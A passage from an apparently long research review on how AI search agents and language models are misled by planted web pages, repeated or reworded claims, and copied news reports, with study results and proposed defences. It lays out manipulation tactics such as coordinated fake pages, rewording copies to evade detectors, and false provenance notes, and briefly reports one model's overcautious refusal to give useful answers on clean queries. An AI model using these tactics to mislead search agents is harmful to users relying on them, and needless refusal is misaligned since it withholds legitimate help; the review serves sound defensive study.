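The other two models, o4-mini and o1-mini, got almost nothing right in either condition. The paper rules out formatting errors but does not otherwise explain such low scores.

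The models barely searched more when the false article was present. GPT-5 averaged 6.61 calls to the search and reading tools, compared with 6.45 without it. The models also remained confident in their wrong answers. One question was about the maximum fine under an invented law. At least four articles gave the correct figure of $2.5 million, but the false article said this figure was widely misreported and the real one was $8.7 million. GPT-4o searched once, read the false article and gave $8.7 million with 90% confidence. GPT-5 read five or six articles in some runs, including true ones, and still gave the wrong figure. The false article used the same debunking trick as the Medium post about Xarumei.

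Shah and Ozgur checked that the questions were answerable by giving 50 of them to people using the same search tool. These people answered 98% correctly without the false article and 93% with it. Each question appeared both with and without the article, so remembering an earlier answer may have helped, but probably not enough to explain the gap between their 93% and GPT-5's 18%.

These models are now old, and because the subjects were invented, the models had no background information that might have made a false claim look suspicious. The result applies best to questions about subjects missing from a model's training data, such as a new law or a recently founded company.

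Further searching can help an agent reject a false claim it has already found. *Is Deep Research Reliable?* (2026) introduced misleading results at different stages of the research. When they came at the start, the agent WebThinker adopted the false conclusion in 27.7% of cases, and another agent, DeerFlow, in 53.3%. When they came just before the agents wrote their reports, the rates rose to 87.7% and 83.3%. Later searches probably let the agents find contrary evidence and drop the false claim. A manipulator can't easily choose when an agent finds a page, but an agent could run a final round of checks before writing.

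### Planted sources that agree

*How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* (2026) tested 13 newer models from several companies on 44 questions about health, finance, consumer technology and legal problems, and varied the kind of planted material. The models received stored Google results in which planted pages had replaced some of the real ones. An answer counted as endorsing the planted claim if it presented the product, service or strategy as a legitimate recommendation, even with a caveat such as "consult a professional". When there were no planted pages, none of the 572 answers endorsed the claim.

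| Planted material | Answers that endorsed the claim, all 13 models |
|---|---|
| Text hidden in a page, or a misleading snippet | under 3% |
| One page that appears authoritative | 14% |
| Three agreeing pages of different kinds | 25% |
| An authoritative page, a review that cites it and a forum thread that cites both | 37% |

The choice of model mattered even more. Claude Sonnet 4.6 endorsed none of the planted claims, GPT-5.4-mini endorsed 0.8%, and Gemini 3 Flash endorsed 31.4%. The number of searches does not explain these differences. GPT-5.4-mini averaged 1.4 searches per question and Gemini 3 Flash 2.7, while DeepSeek V4 Pro searched the most, averaging 4.9, and endorsed 9.1% of the claims. Claude often flagged the planted pages as possibly coordinated and based its answers on the other pages.

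A further test on Gemini 3 Flash compared adding different pages that agreed with repeating the same page. The rate of endorsement was 39% with one page, 55% with two agreeing pages of different kinds, and 77% with three. Repeating the same authoritative page two or three times made almost no difference. Both methods displace real results, so displacement alone can't explain the rise. The model seems to have treated the different pages as separate sources, although one party had written them all. Ross and colleagues saw a similar effect when all their documents supported the correct answer, and this test shows it also occurs with false claims that compete with real pages.

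The same effect limits how much a cautionary prompt helps. The researchers added a prompt that told the model to rank sources by quality, treat web content as potentially hostile and require two or three independent sources before accepting a claim. The rate of endorsement fell from 31.4% to 24.6% for Gemini 3 Flash, from 20.1% to 12.9% for DeepSeek V4 Flash and from 17.4% to 6.1% for MiniMax M2.7. But three planted pages appear to meet the requirement for independent sources, and Gemini still endorsed the claim in 55% of cases when there were three. *SafeSearch*, which tested 17 models on 300 cases, also found that reminders in the prompt offered limited protection.

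A model that does well on one kind of question may fail on another. In each of ten extra cases, the researchers asked for an add-on to OpenClaw, an AI assistant that can act on the user's behalf, and planted three pages recommending one that did not exist. GPT-5.4-mini gave the command to install the fake add-on in all ten. GPT models search so little that the researchers suspect they rely mostly on their training data. That would protect them on familiar subjects such as password managers but not on new software. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rejected all ten fake add-ons, but its caution also kept it from giving a useful answer in any of the ten cases without planted pages.

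These rates come from a simulation that used stored search results. GPT-5.4-mini was one of the models tested, and the study also used it to judge endorsement. A Claude model agreed with every verdict on a sample of GPT-5.4-mini's own answers, so the judge is unlikely to have favoured itself.

### Position in the results

Shah and Ozgur suspect that models rely too much on the top result, but they tested no other position. Because they wrote each false article to fit its question, its relevance could explain the result equally well. Their experiment is better evidence that a false claim in one article can prevail over a true claim in several, so more true articles on the web do not protect an agent that may not read them or weigh them properly.

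Two studies varied the position of misleading pages in the search results, and both found little effect. In *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, agents adopted the false conclusion in 66.2% of cases when the misleading results came first, 65.5% when they were spread through the list and 64.5% when they came last. In *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*, three pages that agreed on a claim led Gemini 3 Flash to endorse it in 77% of cases when they were at the top of the list, 64% in the middle and 77% at the bottom. With about 44 questions for each position, the second test may have been too small to detect a moderate effect.

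A top position does not guarantee that an agent opens a page. *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026) put the page with the correct answer at the top of the first results for two models, Nemotron and Qwen3.5. The models opened a page that could settle the question in only 36% to 46% of runs. Accuracy still rose by 22 percentage points for Qwen3.5 and by 10 points for Nemotron, though the rise for Nemotron could be chance. The gain may have come from the page's presence in the results rather than its rank, because ordinary searches had returned the page in fewer than half of the runs.

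Ranking therefore seems to matter mainly because it determines which pages an agent receives, as the exposure rates in the Cornell study also suggest. Once a false page is in the results, moving it down a few places may not help much. Some proposed defences treat a high search rank as a sign of reliability, which would have made the false articles in the *Synthetic Web* experiment even harder to reject.

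## When repetition outweighs a credible source

A model could resist planted comments if it gave a government agency or a newspaper more weight than an anonymous user. *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) tested 13 language models and found that they favour such institutions. But showing the models the anonymous user's claim twice reversed this preference.

### What earlier experiments left open

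Language models tend to side with the majority of the documents in their prompt. In *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023) first asked eight models questions without any documents and had each model write a passage supporting its own answer. ChatGPT then wrote passages supporting a different answer, and the researchers gave the models various mixtures of the two. Leaving aside answers of "uncertain", ChatGPT kept its original answer 86% of the time when two of three passages supported it, 43% when one of two did, and 30% when one of three did. GPT-4 did so more often, at 91%, 65% and 50%.

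Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Tug-of-War Between Knowledge*, varied the numbers of true and misleading passages given to Llama 2 7B, a small model from Meta, and found the same tendency, which they called "majority rule". But each extra passage in these experiments added both a document and more text, and neither study varied who the passages came from. The results therefore can't show whether the models counted sources or just responded to the amount of text on each side.

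Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024) found in *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* that relevance matters more to models than references or a neutral tone. They gave models one paragraph for "yes" and one for "no" on contested questions, such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer, and then edited the paragraphs. Adding an opening line that named the question made the models side with a paragraph more often. However, the researchers left out the web addresses, so a model could tell a cancer institute from a blog only by the text itself.

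### Invented people and invented sources

Schuster and colleagues wanted questions that no model could answer from memory, so they took 373 fictional people, organisations, buildings and other entities from an existing dataset and changed one attribute at a time. This gave them 7,440 pairs of conflicting descriptions. In one pair, two tables describe a woman called Sarah Kim and differ only in her date of birth, which is 15 October 1986 in one and 14 August 1987 in the other. Without source names, the models chose the altered values about as often as the original ones (49% to 54% of the time), so neither version was noticeably more plausible.

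The sources were fictional too. They included government offices such as the "Civil Registry of Silverbine Heights", newspapers from made-up towns, people with ordinary names, and social media users such as @GrantedMortal7505. A model could so judge only the type of source, not the record of a particular newspaper. All 13 models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run them. They come from the Qwen2.5, OLMo 2, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families and have 3 to 72 billion parameters.

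Each model had to answer A or B, and the researchers recorded the probability it gave to each letter. They defined the source preference for a pair of tables as follows:

source preference = P(A, with sources named) − P(A, without sources)

Suppose a model gives one date of birth a probability of 50% when neither table names a source. If the probability rises to 70% when that date's table names a civil registry and the other table names a social media user, the model's preference for the registry is 20 percentage points. Subtracting the first probability removes any preference the model already had for one date. Many models also favour the first or the second table regardless of its content, so the researchers presented every pair in both orders and averaged the results.

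### Which sources the models preferred

Every model preferred information with a named source, even a social media user, to information marked "No source available". When both tables had a source, the models overall ranked government first, newspapers second, and individual people and social media users last. Eleven of the 13 models preferred both types of institution to both types of individual. The overall ranking stayed the same when the researchers reworded the instructions.

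The models also favoured newspapers with a larger circulation and accounts with more followers. The preference disappeared when the researchers presented the circulation figures as article IDs, so large numbers alone don't explain it. Manipulators can buy followers, so they could exploit this preference if it carries over to real accounts.

A model's stated preferences between sources don't reliably predict how it will treat them. The researchers compared stated and actual preferences in 195 cases, one for each combination of model and pair of source types. In 139 cases, the stated preference was stronger than the actual one but went in the same direction, and in 38 the two went in opposite directions. Some newer models have the same problem. In *What Counts as Evidence?* (2026), three Qwen models with 27 billion parameters almost always identified which source had the better record, but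 swapping the two sources' records changed the models' choices by at most 4 percentage points.

### Two users, or one user twice

To separate majority bias from repetition bias, Schuster and colleagues set one government source against social media users in three ways. The last column of this table shows how much the average source preference changed from a baseline of one government table against one user's table.

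| Condition | Tables for the users' claim | Users who make it | Copies of the table | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-table majority | Two identical tables, each from a different user | 2 | 2 | 33.90 points |
| One-table majority | One table that credits both users | 2 | 1 | 6.17 points |
| Repetition | The same user's table shown twice | 1 | 2 | 30.04 points |

The models responded much more to extra copies of the table than to extra users making the claim. Repetition by a single user had nearly the same effect as the two-table majority, and the one-table majority had far less. A second copy of the table added roughly 28 to 30 points, while a second user's name added only 4 to 6. If the models had counted sources, the two kinds of majority would have had about the same effect, because two users make the claim in both. Repetition would have had no effect, because a user who says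 the same thing twice adds no evidence.

The change was large enough to reverse the ranking. With two copies of the users' table, all 13 models favoured the users' claim over the government's, whether the copies named one user or two. With one table crediting both users, the models still favoured the government. They also mostly favoured two copies marked "No source available" over one table with a named source. Repetition had a stronger effect when neither side had a source, so the models did take credibility into account, but a second copy usually outweighed it.

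Part of the effect may come from the models' tendency to favour certain positions. Suppose a model always chose the claim in the first table. Across all possible orders, it would choose each claim half the time with two tables, but if a third table repeated one of the claims, it would choose that claim two-thirds of the time. That is a rise of 17 percentage points, even though the model based its choice only on position. Real models are probably not that simple, but extra copies help a manipulator whatever the cause.

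A second copy also adds another separate item to the prompt, and the number of items can affect the answer even when no words are repeated. In *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and Wang (2026) gave four small open-weight models 160 words from one document on a contested question, either as one record or as four 40-word records in the same order. Splitting the text raised the probability of the answer it supported by 10 to 33 percentage points. The effect remained when the researchers matched the length and layout of the two versions.

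So some of the apparent effect of repeated words may come from the number of items instead. In a search system, this number depends partly on how the index splits pages into passages. A page that supplies four passages may count for more than an equally long page that supplies one, even if nobody intended it.

Repetition had little effect in two other experiments. In Ross and colleagues' experiment, all the documents supported the same answer, so the added copies and paraphrases had no rival claim to outweigh. In the test of search agents on planted products, repeating one page barely changed how often Gemini 3 Flash endorsed the product, although real pages competed with it. That test used a newer model, which wrote its answers freely. In the experiment with fictional people, by contrast, the models had to choose between two equally plausible claims, so even a weak reason could determine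 their choice.

Repetition therefore probably matters most when a model has little other information. *Not All Answers Are Contextually Persuadable* (2026) examined the effect of repeating an assertion in a prompt more and more times. Some answers changed after enough repetitions, while others never did.

### Paraphrases instead of copies

Schuster and colleagues acknowledge that removing exact copies would have been enough in their experiment, but removing exact copies does not catch reworded ones. In *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?*, Naphade (2026) tested the effect of rewordings with GroupQA. This dataset has 1,635 contested yes-or-no questions, such as whether caffeine improves long-term memory, and 15,058 passages found through Google. The passages came without web addresses or source names.

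Naphade first recorded each model's answer without any passages, then added up to ten passages that opposed it. The passages either came from different web pages or reworded a single passage. The table shows how often each model changed its answer on a random sample of 200 questions.

| Model | Passages from different pages | Rewordings of one passage |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | 67.6% | 76.5% |
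| Gemini 2.5 | 63.7% | 75.6% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 62.9% | 69.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 67.3% | 73.7% |

Rewording one passage worked better than using passages from different pages in all four models, by 6 to 12 percentage points. With 200 questions, the smaller differences could be due to chance, but it is less likely that all four would go the same way by chance. The advantage also depends on the number of passages. For Llama, one or two passages from different pages worked better than the same number of rewordings, and rewordings did better only when more were added.

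Repetition may not be the whole explanation, however. An AI judge rated three-quarters of the passages in GroupQA as weak, so adding more pages often meant adding poor arguments. The language model that wrote the rewordings may also have made the original argument clearer. The experiment shows that rewording can work as well as finding new pages, but it is weaker evidence that models prefer repetition itself.

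The models changed their answers less often when the prompt already contained one passage on each side. For Llama, passages from different pages also became more effective than rewordings, though rewordings still did better in some cases in smaller models. Naphade therefore recommends that systems deliberately retrieve opposing views. This could help on contested subjects, but not in a data void.

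### The comparison with people

Both studies compare their results to the illusory truth effect in people. *CogBias* (2026) summarises the explanation that people find a repeated statement easier to process and mistake this ease for a sign of truth. The effect occurs even when the statement contradicts what they already know.

The models may resemble people only in the outcome. People often see the same claim days apart and may forget where they first saw it. The models had both copies in one prompt, with the same username on each, and a person who saw them side by side would probably notice the repeated username. Neither study examined the models' internal workings, so they can't show that anything like ease of processing is involved.

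*Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?* (2026) tested the comparison more directly by having models rate statements in a simulated social network. Qwen2.5-7B rated repeated statements as truer, but also as more important, interesting and positive. This looks more like a general preference for the familiar, which psychologists call the mere exposure effect, than a change in belief. GPT-5-nano, by contrast, showed no significant effect on truth ratings and rated repeated statements as slightly less interesting.

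### Instructions and fine-tuning

The easiest remedy is to tell the model to disregard repetition. Schuster and colleagues added an instruction to assess the credibility of the sources, which ended: "Simple repetition of information should not influence your choice." This moved the models back towards their original ranking of sources, but only the largest Llama model became consistent with it.

They then trained Gemma 3 4B, one of the smallest models, to ignore repetition. The method uses two copies of the model, a fixed "teacher" and a "student" that learns. The teacher answers each question from two tables, one per side. The student answers it once from the same two tables and once with one of them repeated. Training pushes the student to match the teacher's answer probabilities in both cases, with 20% of the weight on the plain version and 80% on the repeated one. This teaches the student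 to ignore the repetition while keeping the teacher's preferences between sources. A final stage of training used only the plain version, to preserve those preferences further.

The training examples used newspapers and individual people, while the test used government offices, social media users and different fictional entities. Combined with an instruction to consider credibility, the training worked well on this new material:

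| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of repetition, government against no source | 45.9 points | 9.55 points |
| Preference for government over no source | 29.6 points | 21.5 points |
| Effect of repetition, government against social media | 33.2 points | 7.2 points |
| Preference for government over social media | 3.4 points | 9.1 points |

The first row is a 79.2% reduction, and the second means that the model kept 72.5% of its original preference. In the last row, the model hardly preferred government sources to social media before training, so repetition had little preference to outweigh.

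The student copies the teacher's preferences, including any that a manipulator could exploit, such as favoring accounts with many followers. The training examples repeated tables word for word, and the researchers did not test paraphrases, so a manipulator who rewords each copy might get around the training.

Correcting for repetition can also go too far. After training, the two-table majority had an effect closer to that of the one-table majority, so the model gave less weight to a second user who posted the same table. That is reasonable for identical text but would be a mistake with independent reports. When Liu, Zhou and Wang merged passages from four separate sources into one record without changing the words, the probability of the answer those passages supported fell by 9 to 32 percentage points.

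### How far the results carry over

The 30-point effect was measured when models had to choose between two answers without reasoning first. A chatbot can instead report that its sources disagree. Schuster and colleagues added the option "Can't be answered" when testing the ranking of sources, and the ranking still held. Most models rarely chose this option, but Qwen2.5 32B gave it an average probability of 59% when the tables had no sources. The researchers did not offer it in the repetition test, so some models that chose the repeated answer might have declined to answer if they could.

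Reasoning might also help. Naphade found that it changed the models' average answer by less than half a percentage point, but asked them to reason only after they had given a first answer, when they may have been justifying what they had already written. Asking a model to explain its answer is an unreliable check. When Llama 3.1 70B had to name the passage whose removal would change its answer most, it was right only 26% of the time, compared with about 11% for random guessing among nine passages, the average number per question.

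Unlike tables of invented facts, web pages also have dates, links and a style, and they often come from organisations with a known reputation. As with Shah and Ozgur's invented laws and companies, the results apply best to subjects on which a model has little background knowledge.

The models are also much weaker than those in current search products, so the size of the effect may have changed. Newer models can still mistake repeated claims for independent evidence. In *LaunderBench* (2026), seven of the twelve models tested did this with claims that pages had passed along through citations. Honest publishing also creates many opportunities for this mistake. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (2026) linked about one in five sampled news articles to a near-copy from another outlet.

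## Copied news reports counted as confirmation

A small newspaper can't send a reporter to every earthquake, so it buys the story from a news agency such as Reuters, and dozens of other papers print the same text. The papers aren't trying to deceive anyone, but they repeat any mistake the agency made, and a reader who counts them as separate witnesses will trust the story too much. In 2009, *Sailing the Information Ocean with Awareness of Currents*, by Berti-Equille, Das Sarma and colleagues, gave recent examples of false stories that had spread across many sources, including a premature obituary of Steve Jobs and a report that United Airlines had gone bankrupt a second time.

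### Shared mistakes as a sign of copying

The same year, *Integrating Conflicting Data*, by Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava, showed how copying can make majority voting pick wrong answers and how an algorithm can detect the copying. In the paper's example, five databases list where five computer scientists work.

| | Stonebraker | DeWitt | Bernstein | Carey | Halevy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
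| Source 1 | MIT | MSR | MSR | UCI | Google |
| Source 2 | Berkeley | MSR | MSR | AT&T | Google |
| Source 3 | MIT | Wisconsin | MSR | BEA | Washington |
| Source 4 | MIT | Wisconsin | MSR | BEA | Washington |
| Source 5 | MS | Wisconsin | MSR | BEA | Washington |

Source 1 is right about every scientist, but source 3 is wrong about DeWitt, Carey and Halevy. Sources 4 and 5 copied source 3, and source 5 made one mistake in copying. A majority vote therefore gives the wrong answer for those three scientists.

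Agreement alone is weak evidence of copying, because accurate sources also agree with each other. A shared mistake is much stronger evidence, because each question has one right answer but many wrong ones, and two sources working separately will rarely make the same mistake.

The size of the difference can be calculated with the settings Dong and colleagues used in a test on bookshops. They assumed that a source working independently is wrong 20% of the time, that each question has 100 equally likely wrong answers, and that a copier copies 80% of its entries.

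| What two sources give | Probability if they work separately | Probability if one copies the other | Effect on the odds of copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same right answer | 0.64 | 0.768 | × 1.2 |
| The same wrong answer | 0.0004 | 0.16 | × 400 |
| Different answers | 0.36 | 0.072 | × 0.2 |

If the probability of copying starts at 20%, ten shared right answers raise it to only 61%, but if one of the ten is wrong, it rises to 99.8%. The factor of 400 for a shared mistake depends on how many wrong answers are possible. With only two plausible wrong answers, the factor is about 8. Honest sources can also share a popular misconception without copying each other, and one of the paper's extensions allows for some wrong answers being more common than others.

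Detecting copying by looking for shared mistakes is circular, because the algorithm has to know which answers are mistakes. Dong and colleagues' algorithm first guesses who copies whom, votes with the suspected copies discounted, and then uses the result to revise its guess. In the example, it first puts the probability of copying between sources 1 and 2 at 87%, since they share three answers. The vote then favours those answers, and the probability drops to 18%, while the probability of copying among sources 3, 4 and 5 stays high. This corrects the answers for DeWitt and Halevy. To correct the answer for Carey, the algorithm also has to estimate how accurate each source is.

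The test on real data used author lists for 1,263 books from 877 online bookshops. When checked against the covers of 100 books, a majority vote among the shops was right for 71%. Discounting copies raised this to 83%, and the full method reached 89%. Ten shops were probably each copied by more than ten others, but a majority vote among those ten was right for only 58% of books. Being widely copied clearly didn't guarantee accuracy, though using fewer shops may explain part of the drop.

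Dong and colleagues also simulated liars who all gave the same false answer to a question, competing with 25 ordinary sources. When the liars copied all their entries from one another, 1,000 of them failed to change the answer. When they copied only half and filled in the rest at random, six liars could change it. Four could do so if they copied 80% of their entries from a liar that was right about everything except the target. A manipulator could therefore publish accurate material on most subjects and lie about only a few. Changing five answers this way took more than 700 liars, but 100 or fewer could change 50 answers if they copied only half of their entries.

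Comparing mistakes also requires many answers from each source. A new website with a single article offers nothing to compare.

### How much news is copied

Detectors for news usually compare the text instead. Metales and colleagues, in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, split the openings of 200,000 English-language articles published between 2017 and 2019 into overlapping five-word sequences. Their detector links two articles from different outlets if they share about 60% of these sequences. It found a near-copy for 18.9% of the articles. The true share is probably higher, because the sample contained only about 28% of the archive and many copies would have been in the rest.

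The researchers classified 150 of the linked pairs, using labels that an AI assistant drafted and two of them partly checked:

| Reason for the match | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Same news-agency story | 52 |
| Papers with the same owner | 40 |
| Other licensed material, such as columns | 22 |
| Same press release | 8 |
| One outlet republishing another's article | 1 |
| False match | 27 |

All the false matches came from standard text such as login pages. Ignoring lines that recur across many articles removed most of these false matches and left the overall figure at 18.9%. Fewer than half of the 123 real matches were agency stories, so a system that only looks for a Reuters or Associated Press credit would miss many copies.

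### Three reprints instead of one report

To test whether models mistake reprints for confirmation, Metales and colleagues invented people, claims about them, and newspapers to report those claims. One claim was that someone named Ta Tasken was born in Lima. Four models acted as fact-checkers and had to judge each claim "true" or "false". The table shows how often they accepted 80 false claims about these people.

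| Reports shown | Llama 3.2 (3B) | phi4 (14B) | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One report | 6% | 21% | 93% | 64% |
| Three identical reports from three papers | 71% | 90% | 100% | 76% |
| Three identical reports from one paper | 0% | 62% | 100% | 61% |
| Three reports in different words | 34% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Three identical reports, with a note that they are one source | 74% | 82% | 79% | 0% |

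A model makes a mistake when it becomes much more confident in one of these claims because two other papers reprinted the report, as Llama 3.2 and phi4, both small models, clearly did. Gemini Flash already accepted the claims after one report, and the rise for Gemini Pro could be chance. Accepting a claim is not a mistake in itself, because a newspaper usually gets a birthplace right and the models had no way to tell the false claims from the true ones about invented people, which they accepted about as often.

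Repetition made the models more likely to accept claims even when they could answer "unsure" instead of having to choose between true and false. With that option, phi4 accepted 33% of the claims after one report and 96% after three copies. Gemini Pro went from 11% to 59%, and to 100% when the three reports were worded differently. A manipulator would therefore do better against Gemini Pro, the strongest model in the test, by having a language model reword each copy than by reprinting the same text.

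More copies did not always make a model more likely to accept a claim. With ten identical reports, Llama 3.2 accepted 44% of the claims and phi4 accepted 50%, both well below their rates with three. Some of phi4's answers ran past the length limit, but that explains only a small part of its drop.

The note in the last row described all the reports as reprints of one agency story. Llama 3.2 and phi4 ignored it. Gemini Pro overreacted and rejected every claim. Three reprints are worth as much as one report, so it should have accepted about 64% of the claims, as it did when given one report. With the note, it also rejected the true claims about invented people. When the researchers described three differently worded reports as rewrites of one story, Gemini Pro's acceptance rate fell from 100% to 36%.

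If a system passes on notes about shared origins without checking them, someone could discredit true reports by falsely claiming that they all come from one source. False notes calling copies independent did not significantly raise acceptance in any model.

### Showing one report per copy chain

Because the note didn't work on the small models, Metales and colleagues tried filtering out the copies before they reach the model. The filter groups the reports into copy chains and passes on only the earliest report from each. They tested it in a simulation of a small model that keeps learning from the news, in which a judge has to approve each claim before the model learns it. The same four models served as judges. Each false claim came with one original report and ten reprints. The simulated detector recognised 92% of the reprints, the same share as the real detector had in a test on lightly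 edited copies.

| Judge | Copied lies accepted: all reports → one per chain | True claims accepted: all reports → one per chain |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 | 56% → 35% | 28% → 24% |
| phi4 | 57% → 33% | 51% → 50% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 75% → 65% | 85% → 84% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63% → 47% | 69% → 67% |

The filter helped every judge but lost a few true claims. It helped Gemini Flash least, because that model accepts a claim after one report, so removing extra reports makes little difference.

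Simple counting rules did much worse. A rule that accepted any claim with three reports let in all the copied lies and only a quarter of the true claims. Requiring two separate chains let in 57% of the lies and half of the true claims. In the simulation, half of the true claims came from a single source, so any rule that requires two sources rejects them.

A manipulator can beat the detector by publishing more copies, because each copy it misses looks like a new source. If the detector misses 8% of copies and the misses are unrelated, the chance that it misses at least one is 57% with ten copies (1 − 0.92¹⁰) and 92% with 30. The assumption that misses are unrelated turned out to be too pessimistic when the researchers ran their detectors on actual rewritten articles.

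### Copies in new words

The text detector linked none of 600 rewritten articles to their originals. Metales and colleagues had phi4, Llama 3.2 and Gemini Flash each reword 200 articles while keeping every fact, name and number. A five-word sequence no longer matches if one word in it changes, so changing every fifth word leaves none intact. The typical rewrite shared 4% to 6% of its sequences with the original, below the required 60%.

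A rewrite mentions mostly the same people, places and figures as the original, whereas a reporter who covers the event separately usually finds another witness or a new number. The researchers therefore measured what share of the names, numbers and quotations in a later report did not appear in the earlier one. If two of ten such items are new, the share is 0.2, and any report with a share below 0.4 counts as a copy.

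This test caught 91% of phi4's rewrites, 90% of Gemini Flash's and 81% of Llama's. It wrongly flagged one of 100 pairs that two of the researchers agreed were independent reports of the same event. When the researchers told phi4 to add a few invented details so that the copy would read like original reporting, the test still caught 74%.

The test did badly on ordinary journalism. Reporters who work from a press release or agency story often add their own names and figures, and the test caught only 17% of 63 pairs of a source and a report based on it. The test also ignores what a report says about the people it names. It treats "the minister confirmed" and "the minister denied" as the same, so it might merge a short denial with the story it denies. A filter that keeps the earliest report would then discard the denial.

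For a more realistic trial, the researchers inserted their claims into 15,084 real news articles and ran both detectors on them.

| How the lie spread | phi4: all reports → one per chain | Llama 3.2: all reports → one per chain |
|---|---|---|
| Reprints | 57% → 9% | 56% → 7% |
| Rewrites | 67% → 14% | 62% → 9% |
| Rewrites with invented details | 67% → 34% | 62% → 25% |
| Two outlets making the same false claim separately | 62% → 61% | 30% → 30% |

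The results for reprints look better than they should, because the researchers had used the same text detector to find those reprints. The results for rewrites do not have this problem, and they are better than the simulation predicted, partly because the misses were concentrated in a few stories. The entity test caught all ten plain rewrites in 17 of the 20 sets.

Removing the repetition also led the models to accept fewer true claims. The share that phi4 accepted fell by 2.4 percentage points, while the share that Llama 3.2 accepted fell by almost a third, from 34% to 24%. Repetition had made Llama more likely to accept true claims as well as false ones.

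The case in the last row remains unsolved. Two outlets can agree to publish the same lie and each write its own article, with its own witnesses and details. Neither copies the other, so the filter removes neither article. Metales and colleagues suggest checking who owns the outlets, when they published, which agencies they credit and which errors they share. These clues are sensible, but manipulators can register websites under different names, publish days apart, and make their fake articles look unlike each other.

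### Reports that look the same either way

*Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (Bara, 2026) proves with a simple example that no detector that reads only the reports can be right in every case. In the example, two reports, each right 70% of the time, support a claim that initially had a 50% chance of being true. If the second report is a copy of the first, the probability of the claim is 0.70. If its author investigated separately, the probability is 0.845. The text of the reports can be the same in both cases, so any fixed rule that reads only the text must give the same probability for both, and it will be off by at least 0.07 in one of them.

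The proof rules out only a method that never fails, and the entity test shows that using similarity can usually work for some kinds of copying.

Bara also tested what happens when a system ignores that its evidence shares an origin. A small Claude model read memos about a fictional company and estimated its revenue, and a formula combined the estimates into a range that should contain the true figure 95% of the time. With one estimate, the range contained it 94% of the time. With 32 estimates from the same memo, treated as independent, that fell to 26%. With 16 estimates, each from a different memo, it was 93%, so the drop came from treating estimates from the same memo as independent.

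Having the model read the same memo again added little, because it tended to repeat its mistakes (the correlation between its reading errors was about 0.72). An AI system that sends several copies of one model to read the same web page therefore gains much less than the number of copies suggests.

In another experiment, a program estimated how many memos four written explanations were based on by measuring how similar the explanations were. Changing their style changed its average estimate by 1.4, while changing the true number of memos from one to four changed it by only 0.04. This is a harder test than real news, because Bara had replaced the explanations with template sentences that contained nothing specific to any memo. The entity test works on news because names and figures usually stay in a story when it is rewritten.

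Developers have begun to assess the number of sources and their independence separately. *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (2026) includes a grading scheme in which one step checks that an answer draws on at least two sources and a later step checks whether those sources are independent. This is better than rewarding the count alone, but Bara's result also applies here if the later step relies only on the documents.

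### The cost of counting each source once

Journalists often require two independent sources for a story, however many papers have printed it. The same reasoning suggests telling a model to count each original source once. This is correct when later reports only copy the original, but it discards evidence when they are only partly dependent on it.

Shao and colleagues measured the effect of instructing models to use only the earliest report from each source. They used 2,976 small artificial cases with known correct probabilities. Each case has two sources with three reports apiece. Every report is right 65% of the time, and reports from the same source depend on each other to one of four degrees. The prompt includes all of this information, including which reports share a source. Each model estimated the probability of a claim twice, once with the instruction and once without special instructions.

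Without the instruction, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol gave the correct probability to within 0.001 in all but one or two cases. With the instruction, they followed the rule in every case and became less accurate wherever the reports were not pure copies. For example, if the odds start even and all six reports are independent (dependence 0) and support the claim, the correct probability is 0.976, but counting only two of the reports gives 0.775.

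The table gives the average squared distance from the correct probability. An error of 0.044 corresponds to being off by about 21 percentage points.

| Dependence | Opus and Sol, with the instruction | Haiku, without it | Haiku, with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.044 | 0.014 | 0.043 |
| 0.3 | 0.023 | 0.019 | 0.025 |
| 0.6 | 0.012 | 0.022 | 0.013 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.031 | 0.001 |

Claude Haiku 5.5, a smaller model, gave too much weight to agreeing reports from one source at every level of dependence. The instruction made it worse when the reports were independent or nearly so, and better when they were close to copies. GPT-6 Luna mostly ignored the instruction. At dependence 0, it gave the rule's answer in only 165 of 744 cases, and in nearly all of those the rule's answer was the starting probability. Its error still fell from 0.079 to 0.065, because its answers had been too close to the starting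 probability and the instruction moved them in the right direction. Checking only whether the models followed the instruction would therefore be misleading, since it made Opus and Sol, which followed it, less accurate and Luna more accurate.

A gentler note told the model that copies add nothing, that different reports from one source may add something, and that it should avoid both kinds of error. This note did almost no harm, but it also helped less where help was needed. For Haiku at full dependence, it reduced the error by 0.003, compared with 0.030 for the stricter rule. Shao and colleagues also cite *Copies or Sources?* (2026), in which statements about sources slightly weakened the effect of documents that were not copies.

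A rule that gives each source one vote can use the majority of the source's three reports instead of its earliest report. Shao and colleagues calculate that this lowers the rule's error at dependence 0 from 0.045 to 0.019. Using the majority is also harder to exploit. If only the earliest report counts, whoever publishes first decides the whole group's vote, and a manipulator can often arrange to be early. Another approach is to discount overlapping evidence outside the model, as *Consensus Is Not Evidence* (2026) does for documents that several searches return.

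The near-perfect scores of Opus and Sol show that the best models can now do this arithmetic when given the numbers. In a further test, Shao and colleagues withheld the exact figures and described the dependence in words, as one of four levels. On 998 cases where both models had matched the correct probability every time, Opus now matched it in 319 and Sol in 435, because they no longer had the information needed to calculate it. Web search results usually don't include even a verbal description of how the pages depend on one another.

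## Circular citations and records of origin

Reprints and rewrites of a news story share names and figures that a detector can compare. Web pages also repeat one another's claims, each in its own words and with its own added details. If the pages link to where they found a claim, a reader can trace it back. In *circular reporting*, a claim seems to have several sources but all of them lead back to one, sometimes because the first source later cites the pages that copied it.

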